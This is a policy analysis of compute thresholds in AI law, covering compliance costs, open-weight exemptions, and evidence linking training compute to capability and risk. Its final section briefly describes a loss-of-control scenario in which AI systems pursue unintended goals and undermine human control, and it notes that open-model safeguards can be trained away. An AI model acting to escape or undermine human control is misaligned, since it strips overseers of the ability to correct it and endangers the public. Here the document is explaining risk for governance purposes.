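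| California, 10^26 | Publication and incident reports; a risk plan if revenue is high | No | Classification with fairly light duties |
| Illinois, 10^26 | Similar to California, plus a yearly audit if revenue is high | No | Classification with a heavier duty |
| Sanders–Casar pause, 10^25 (bill) | Work stops until the new department has rules, then requires a charter | No | Classification with the heaviest duty |

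As written, the EU's threshold is the closest to a first filter, but so far it has worked more like a final classification. A request for an exception does not suspend the duties, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a ruling on any request.

California's threshold classifies each model, but its supporters defend it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules by acting too early or leave society exposed to serious harm by waiting. Published risk plans and incident reports would help the legislature decide whether heavier duties are necessary. The American Enterprise Institute also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

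### Why compute should only select models

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as a first filter because several steps separate an operation count from a harm. Compute correlates with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. For example, if each were 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

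Measures more accurate than training compute, such as tests for dangerous abilities, take longer, cost more and can't be used until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger cheap duties that a regulator can later lift, and that a better one can justify costly and lasting duties. They would use a compute threshold to show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend money on understanding those risks. The results of the tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

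They make two exceptions. The first is security against theft, which must be in place before test results are available. A compute threshold can therefore trigger strong security requirements from the start, as long as the developer can relax them if the model turns out to be harmless. The second is a threshold so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. Heim has proposed, for example, that the largest providers of computing power should have to verify who their customers are.

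They argue that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. Discrimination in hiring depends largely on how an employer uses a model, and copyright and privacy problems arise with models of any size. Ordinary liability and criminal law should also apply regardless of training compute.

The Institute for Law & AI's article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likewise treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It suggests that a law could require capability tests for every model above the threshold, or use them to bring in dangerous models from below it. Even without a threshold, a court might consider the scale of training as one of several factors in deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm.

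Using compute only as a first filter can still burden developers. The article describes a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. An official would examine each case, so compute alone would not decide the outcome, but every developer above the threshold would have to wait for the decision.

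The approach also depends on officials carrying out the second examination, and the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. If they cannot keep up, notifications go unread or the automatic duties stay in place by default.

### An invented screening example

Suppose developers release 60 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous, though nobody knows which. A compute threshold selects 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. These numbers are invented.

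| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The threshold is informative, because a model above it has a 27% chance of being dangerous, compared with only 7% for a model below it. But it misses two dangerous models (false negatives) and selects 22 harmless ones (false positives).

How much it matters that the threshold selects 22 harmless models depends on what their developers have to do. Suppose that a notification costs a developer $35,000, an outside audit $2 million and a ban $200 million in lost business. Regulators worried about the two dangerous models the threshold misses might lower it until it selects 45 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, but that would add 13 harmless models.

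| Duty | Cost per model | Cost for the 22 harmless models | Extra cost for 13 more harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $35,000 | $770,000 | $455,000 |
| Audit | $2 million | $44 million | $26 million |
| Ban | $200 million | $4.4 billion | $2.6 billion |

If developers only have to notify the government, the errors are tolerable. The developers of the harmless models would lose $770,000 in total, and with a lower threshold the government would learn about two more dangerous models for another $455,000. Requiring audits at the original threshold would waste $44 million, and a ban there would block 22 useful products to stop 8 dangerous ones. These figures illustrate Heim and Koessler's advice that, other things being equal, a stricter duty should have a higher threshold.

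The $44 million may be a small price, since a single disaster might cost billions of dollars, but officials could get most of the protection for less by testing the models first. Suppose tests cost $200,000 a model, recognise 7 of the 8 dangerous models above the line and wrongly flag 2 of the 22 harmless ones. Only those nine models would then need an audit. The tests and audits together would cost $24 million, compared with $60 million for auditing all 30, although one more dangerous model would go unaudited.

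Testing only the models above the threshold can clear the harmless ones, but it cannot find the two dangerous models below it. A first filter should therefore be low enough to miss few dangerous models, and the law should have another way to reach those it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, but California and South Korea have no other way to reach such models.

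### Duties from lightest to heaviest

The table ranks duties by how much a developer loses if its model is above the line but harmless.

| Duty | Where it appears | What the developer of a harmless model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Notify or report to a regulator | EU; 2023 US order | Staff time |
| Publish facts about the model and report serious incidents | California, for every developer above the line | Staff time and some commercial secrecy |
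| Write, publish and follow a risk plan | California and New York, for companies with revenue above $500 million | Staff time, and the freedom to depart from its own plan |
| Test the model, reduce its risks and secure it | EU; in part South Korea | Testing and security costs, and perhaps a later release |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois, for companies with revenue above $500 million | Fees, and control over who sees confidential material |
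| Get permission before training or release | Proposals only | Months of delay |
| Stop work | Proposals only | The model |

The middle of the ranking is debatable, because thorough testing of a frontier model could cost more than an audit. The audit ranks higher here because an outsider inspects the company's work, whereas the EU leaves most of the testing to the developer. According to the research memo *AI Audits*, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not themselves require an outside audit. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to include any results from independent evaluators in their report on the model, or to explain why they have none.

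Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. An early version of New York's law had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

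Dunne (2026) sees the three state laws as layers that seem coordinated, with California's requiring transparency, New York's creating an oversight office and Illinois's requiring an audit. A company that sells the same model in all three states has to meet the strictest requirements, so Illinois's audit may in effect apply nationally to the largest developers.

In Illinois, compute and revenue determine which companies must have an audit, regardless of evidence about a particular model. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, this is a heavy duty to base on a crude measure, though the revenue condition brings it close to their exception for a few rich companies. The audit also checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, which should be simpler if its model is harmless.

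*AI Audits* suggests a compromise closer to a first filter. Every covered developer would publish a plan and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. A regulator could then demand an outside evaluation after a specific event, such as a major increase in the model's abilities, a safety incident or a discovery that nobody could repeat the tests.

### What compliance costs

Cost estimates for the lighter duties vary widely. The Commerce Department expected the reporting rule it proposed in 2024 to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) divides those hours by fifteen, the most companies the department expected to cover, to get 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California study of the state's privacy rules, that comes to about $33,500 a year.

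Industry groups including the US Chamber of Commerce told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, the head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. That is 17 to 24 times the figure derived from the official estimate, and AEI does not report how Wan's estimate was calculated.

AEI also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. This is weak evidence that the official figure was too low, because the highest estimate is about four times the lowest and the chatbots have no experience of filing such reports.

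Official estimates generally have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found that 76 gave no cost in dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Cost estimates also depend on the hourly rate. California's economists allowed 120 hours for a privacy risk assessment at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. At $148 an hour, a market rate for outside consultants, the same work would cost $17,760.

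These figures cover only paperwork, not the outside audits, security and model testing that heavier laws require. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assume, the official estimate of $33,500 is about 0.05% of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations and 0.5% of the cost of a run of 10^25. Wan's highest figure is 1.2% of the cost of the larger run and nearly 12% of the cost of the smaller one.

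### Do fixed costs favour large firms?

A report takes about as much work for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000, so the smaller company spends a larger share of its budget on it. Investors often make this objection. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups, complain in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that many state bills require complex and costly administrative processes. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, made the objection to Anthropic's draft bill, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. In October he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that the cost to smaller developers could give better-funded laboratories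 an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Some of the figures in this debate concern other kinds of law. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. Its main example is a hiring tool that must satisfy separate rules in California, Colorado and New York City. Those rules depend on how an employer uses the tool, so a small company can't avoid them by training a small model.

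Supporters of compute thresholds reply that few companies are above the line and that it spares small developers. The Commerce Department's range of zero to fifteen companies supports the first claim for a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024. A small developer can also show that it is exempt with a short calculation. If a law instead covered models based on their dangerous abilities, that developer might have to pay for expensive tests to learn that it had no duties. Revenue conditions like California's protect small developers further.

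This reply gets weaker each year the threshold stays fixed. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. The number of developers would be smaller, since the 33 models above 10^25 in June 2025 came from 12 developers. At the same ratio, the European forecast implies roughly 40 to 110 developers.

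A study for the Commission by Heim and three other researchers recommended using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*). A threshold that selects a hundred or more models no longer serves that purpose.

Cheaper chips have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $17.5 million in 2028, and Wan's highest estimate of the paperwork cost would rise from 1.2% of the training cost to 4.7%. A reporting duty at 10^26 is therefore hard to call a serious burden today, but heavier duties at the same threshold could become one.

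The Center for Data Innovation, whose work generally favours light regulation, calls the cost of covering harmless models a "compliance tax" and says that a regime meant for exceptional models loses focus as ordinary ones enter it. Some large developers have nevertheless supported the stricter laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The endorsement could reflect concern about safety, the lower relative cost of compliance for a large company, or both, so it is poor evidence either way about the effect on competition.

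### Work built on other people's models

Many start-ups download a large model instead of training their own, then adapt it to a task such as summarising medical records. If a law counted the original training compute toward a start-up's total, a company that spent $70,000 on fine-tuning could have the same duties as a frontier laboratory.

The EU's one-third rule addresses this objection for most companies, since typical fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden.

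American law is less clear. The definitions in California's law and the FRONTIER Act leave open whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the original developer's operations as well as its own. A start-up that fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might therefore be a frontier developer or not, depending on whether those operations count. A fractional threshold for modifications, like the EU's, would remove the doubt.

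The Center for Data Innovation raises the opposite problem, that derived models can be too easy to exempt. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with less precision, and pruning deletes the least useful ones. Sparse upcycling copies parts of a trained model into several specialised parts and trains them further. Like distillation, these methods can preserve much of the original's behaviour with little extra compute, so a derived model may be almost as capable as a covered one without being covered. New York's rule for distilled models would have covered some of these models, but amendments in March 2026 removed it.

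A law that sets a compute threshold for modified models can burden harmless adaptations while overlooking powerful ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the powerful adaptations but also burden more of the harmless ones. Examining a few modified models individually would avoid this trade-off, but someone would first have to identify which ones to examine.

### Weights that anyone can modify

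Open-source developers object that some duties assume control they do not have. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot see what they do with it, fix every copy or withdraw it, and anyone with the weights can train away its safeguards. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, which includes its use under the Commission's guidelines. If a regulator read that duty strictly, no developer of an open-weight model could fulfil it, and the threshold would in effect ban the open release of any model above it.

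Some duties don't have this problem. Before releasing the weights, a developer can notify the regulator, document the model, protect the weights, and test the model, including how it behaves when someone deliberately removes its safeguards. With its one-third rule, the Commission appears to assume that the original developer can anticipate small modifications. Its guidelines move responsibility to the modifier only for larger changes, on the grounds that the original developer could not reasonably foresee their risks.

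*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It suggests that open models may need a lower threshold for some duties, because anyone can train them further and nobody can recall them. According to the article, current methods can improve a trained model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. An open model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with between 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least decide who makes such improvements.

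Companies argue against extra duties by pointing to the benefits of openness. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against possible federal restrictions on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), who supports the letter's position, quotes its arguments that such models increase competition, lower costs and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but later did, while Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since companies that run their own models need chips, but the benefits are real. They are a strong argument against banning open release and a much weaker one against requiring developers to test a model first.

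### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the ordinary duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that a fully open model already gives the public much of the information in that documentation. Publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, however, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

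To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer may not make money from access to it. The Commission's guidelines turn this into fairly strict tests:

| Compatible with the exemption | Incompatible with it |
|---|---|
| Requiring users to credit the original developer | Allowing only research or other non-commercial use |
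| Requiring people who pass the model on to use the same terms | Forbidding people to pass the model on |
| Restricting uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate | Requiring another licence above a certain number of users |
| Verifying users for security reasons, without unfair discrimination | Charging for commercial use |
| | Offering the model only on the developer's own website, with payment or advertising |
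| | Collecting personal data for anything except the model's security |

Many models that people call open do not meet these conditions. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission. The rule against exclusive hosting seems to let a developer sell a hosted version, provided that anyone can also download the model for free.

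A developer loses the open-source exemption if it changes the licence or starts charging for access. It also loses the exemption if the model enters the systemic-risk category, either by crossing 10^25 operations or through designation by the Commission, even if the model remains open. Openness may make a model easier to inspect, but it does not reduce the harm a dangerous ability could cause.

Suppose a non-profit group outside the EU releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations under a qualifying licence. It only has to provide a copyright policy and a training summary. The group then improves the model with another 2 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It must now also write both sets of documentation, appoint a representative and take on all the systemic-risk duties, including protecting the model against theft, even though anyone can already download the first version.

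The group can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the category and the group should regain the exemption. Until then, the group has all the duties. These appear to cover the first version too, including copies the group cannot change or recall, because the Commission treats successive versions from the same developer as a single model.

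## How closely training compute tracks capability

The non-profit group is in difficulty because its model passed 10^25 operations while remaining weaker than the best models. Such cases should be uncommon if more training compute generally produces a more capable model, which is the second premise of the argument for thresholds. Researchers test this premise by comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them. Most of the compute figures are outside estimates because many developers keep their totals secret.

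### Scores rise with compute

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, compares models' training compute with their scores on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5 consists of hard competition math problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 operations did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but individual models were much further from the trend than on GPQA Diamond. Denain gives no measure of fit for either trend, and many of the strongest models are missing because they had no compute estimates.

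A single benchmark is of little use once most models score close to zero or close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

score = S(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. Neither compute nor release date went into the calculation, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise with compute.

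It does rise, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues describe the relation as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for everything else, chiefly the quality of the algorithms and data. To isolate k they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39 units. That is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The families ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 units per tenfold increase, a wide spread for three groups of models from one company.

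*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. The researchers used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated a curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute. When they fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones, it held on four of six tasks, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

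### What release date explains

Developers have used more compute and found better methods each year, so a trend drawn through models of all dates mixes the two effects. When Ho and colleagues fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate, they got a k of 0.22, or about 0.51 units for each tenfold increase in compute. When they added release date to the regression, models gained 0.37 units a year at constant compute, and the compute needed for a given capability fell about twentyfold a year. Together, these results imply a k of about 0.12, or 0.28 units per tenfold increase, so nearly half of the apparent effect of compute was due to when the models were built.

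Other ways of holding compute fixed give similar estimates. The method based on the Llama families gives a gain of about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Ho and colleagues also directly compared models of nearly equal compute and found a median gain of 0.4 units a year, though individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. The most capable models of their time improved by about 0.55 units a year. If 0.3 of that came from better methods, slightly more than half of frontier progress would have happened without any growth in compute.

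*One Capability or Many?* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effects of compute and release date. It reduced many benchmarks to a few underlying factors and found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main one. Among the 58 models with known compute, correcting the scores for release date cut that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation by 16.5 percentage points. Correcting for compute as well cut it by only a further 9.3 points, probably because later models are also larger, so date and compute carry much of the same information.

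Estimates also differ on how much progress comes from scaling. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) fitted models' errors to training compute from late 2022 onwards, allowing for date and developer, and concluded that scaling is still the main source of progress at the frontier. The analysis needs parameter and data counts, which are scarce for large proprietary models, so its sample is smallest for the models that thresholds are meant to cover.

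### Models near the threshold

Compute can be a good guide to capability across the whole field and a poor one among models close to a legal line. The reason is statistical. If capability rises by s units for each tenfold increase in compute, models typically differ from the average by d orders of magnitude of compute, and models with equal compute typically differ from the trend by e units, then

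share of variation explained by compute = (s × d)² / ((s × d)² + e²)

If s is 0.39 and e is 0.25 (an invented figure), compute would explain about 85% of the variation in a sample that includes everything from student projects to the largest models, where d might be 1.5. With the same trend and scatter, it would explain about 9% in a sample of models within a factor of two or so of the threshold, where d is about 0.2.

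In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. By the estimates Ho and colleagues use, GPT-5 was trained with around a fifth of Grok 4's compute, but it had a higher capability score, 2.65 against 2.51. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations, scored only 2.09.

Data are also scarce around the American figure of 10^26 operations. When Ho and colleagues compared models with nearly equal compute, they found enough models to fit trends up to about 3 × 10^25 operations, and again from about 3.5 × 10^26 upward, where each group had three models. They report no trend for the range in between. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which discusses the public version of the same scale, suggests that compute figures are much rarer for recent closed models and that Epoch AI tests small models less consistently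 than frontier ones.

### Why equal compute gives unequal capability

Newer models often beat older ones trained with the same compute. Denain cites DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 as examples and attributes the difference to better algorithms. Training data also affects capability. Phi-4 was trained partly on text that GPT-4o, a stronger model, had written for that purpose. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that producing this text took about a quarter as much compute as Phi-4's pre-training.

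Reinforcement learning has changed the relation between training compute and capability most. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more of it reliably produced a better model. But Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o further training in step-by-step reasoning, using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. On Denain's trends, gains of that size would have taken about 260 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and 440 times on MATH Level 5. The comparison is rough, because o1 also uses more compute to answer each question and the trends may not hold near the maximum score. Still, no plausible correction would reduce 260 times to 1.1 times, the most that o1 took on Epoch AI's estimate.

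OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures that show the same thing from the inside. Scaling laws link compute only to loss, so the case for thresholds also needs loss to track capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer on whether laboratories should limit themselves by loss, set loss beside Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers for four OpenAI models:

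| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text equally well before reinforcement learning, but their scores differ by 22 points after it. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but is weaker than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

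Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the general change to April 2024, when the best score on Epoch's index began rising about 90% faster, roughly as reasoning models arrived. A rule for predicting capability from compute, fitted to earlier models, would probably have become inaccurate at that point. Ho and colleagues found that even a straight-line trend over time, fitted to frontier models released up to September 2024, slightly underestimates the capabilities of those released in the following year.

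A developer can also save compute through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and used 3% of the training compute. Most rules that count only the small model's own training would miss nearly all the compute behind its abilities.

The last cause arises after training. A developer or user can have a finished model work longer on a problem, try many answers and keep the best, or use tools such as a web browser and a code editor. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. But extra computation eventually stops helping, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to use most of it.

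Newer models have made better use of large inference budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models at the largest budget it tested and found that later releases solved more tasks on five of six benchmarks. The rank correlation between release date and success was 0.94 for hacking challenges and close to zero for a benchmark of medical questions. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ widely in hacking ability while performing similarly on medical questions.

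### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

All these improvements lower the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. The central estimate from Ho and colleagues is a sixfold reduction each year. If a level of performance takes 10^26 operations today, then after t years it takes

F(t) = 10^26 × 6^(−t)

If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold each year, it drops from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.29 years (15 months). On this estimate, performance that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 10^25 now.

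The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because it depends on k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress, and the estimated saving in compute is larger. The table shows how long the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take under six of Ho and colleagues' estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest from the Llama families | None | Never |
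| One line through all models, following the most capable | 2.7 times | 28 months |
| Central estimate from the Llama families | 6 times | 15 months |
| Same method, following the most efficient models | 9 times | 13 months |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 times | 9 months |
| Highest from the Llama families | 50 times | 7 months |

The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check. Developers may also tune small models to do well on popular tests, which would make the models look more efficient than they are. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which developers publish scores with those on which they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the first group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Tuning of that size would not change the general result, though it could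 matter over a few months.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The strongest evidence about models near the American threshold comes from the same post by Kaplan, published on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of them took far less and that outsiders had tended to overestimate the totals, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to algorithms improving fast enough to account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, even without deliberately slowing its research.

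Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence than any outside estimate because the company knows its own compute totals. But Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and the disclosure helps its case. Still, this would be an awkward figure for Anthropic to invent, because it means most of the company's models fall below the threshold in California's law.

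Anthropic's disclosure leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know. It gives no total for any model and does not name the models that took more than 10^26. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. It is less clear whether it includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is private, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned.

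The word "most" matters as well. A commenter on the same post, Vladimir_Nesov, guesses from prices and chip counts that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus took less. If he is right, the strongest Claude models are still above the American threshold, and the disclosure shows that a developer can advance the frontier below 10^26 but not that it can keep the lead with models below that threshold.

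The disclosure also casts some doubt on the regressions. If outsiders overestimated the compute used to train efficient models, those models would look less efficient than they were and so appear closer to the trend. The true scatter would then be larger than the charts show, at least where the data include such estimates.

### Hooker's critique

The best-known early case against compute thresholds is the July 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* by Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who led the AI company Cohere's research lab at the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts her argument that the relation between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her reasons was that people can improve a finished model without using more training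 compute. She also thought policymakers were overestimating their ability to predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

Her claim that the relation was changing quickly has held up well. She published it two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, and the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have since grown more than defenders of thresholds allowed for. In the same year, Heim and Koessler expected post-training techniques to be worth at most a twentyfold increase in compute. Anthropic's disclosure also supports her argument about fixed thresholds, since frontier models in 2026 fell below an amount of training compute that no officially reported model had reached when she wrote.

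Evidence that training compute predicts capability is mixed. Zhang and colleagues could use pre-training compute to predict later models' best attainable scores on most of the tasks they tested, but not in mathematics, where progress was fastest. Regulators would care most about such fast-moving abilities. These regressions cannot settle Hooker's main conclusion, that thresholds fail to reduce risk, because that depends on more than capability.

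In every regression described here, more compute gives a better model when the methods are the same. These results count against the view, which some readers took from the essay, that scale no longer mattered much.

### The largest runs still tend to give the strongest models

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because a threshold used as a first filter does not have to rank models correctly. Epoch AI lists the ways in which compute misleads, but still expects frontier capabilities to keep arising "at the top of compute spend". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly claims that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute does, if one adjusts compute for better software.

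This is to be expected, because a developer that discovers a more efficient method can use it in a large run as well as in a small one. Better methods therefore improve models of every size without shrinking the advantage of larger runs. Anthropic's recent models fit the pattern. Fable 5.2 has a larger pre-trained base than Opus 5.5 and scores higher on the company's index, 179.4 against 177.4, according to 机器之心. But a few months of other improvements can matter more than size within a generation. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5.

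The defence is weakest when developers adopt a new method at different times or to different degrees. In early 2025, a rule that selected only the largest runs would have picked GPT-4.5 ahead of o1, even though o1 was the stronger model. The problem is limited because most leading developers took up reasoning training within about a year, and those that did generally had the most compute. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final run. A company's total supply of compute may therefore be a better indicator of its position than the amount used for any one of its models.

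Heim and Koessler see promise in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic efficiency and would correct for much of the drift. Efficiency is hard to measure, however, and Ho and colleagues could estimate it only from the scores of finished models. A regulator could assume an industry-wide average gain in advance, such as sixfold a year, but that would understate the gains of the most efficient developers, who are most likely to reach the frontier with less compute than the threshold.

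## How closely training compute tracks risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Risk is the likely harm, which also depends on who can use the model, its safeguards, how people deploy it and whether it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Bommasani and colleagues argued against relying on compute alone partly because it doesn't account for how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.

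The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. This requires a system with the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Training compute is evidence only about the ability. A weaker model with harmful tendencies and access to a company's servers could do more damage than a stronger one in a sealed test environment. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it lists compute as one of several factors used to sort models into risk tiers, alongside capabilities, impact and reach.

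Persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers have measured the effect of compute directly. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of 17 models in which each tenfold increase in training compute made a model about 1.8 percentage points better at changing people's minds. In some studies, tailoring the message to the reader added about 3 points, as much as a 45-fold increase in compute would, but in others it added almost nothing. The effect may be much smaller outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people widely shared the material. This is perhaps because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it.

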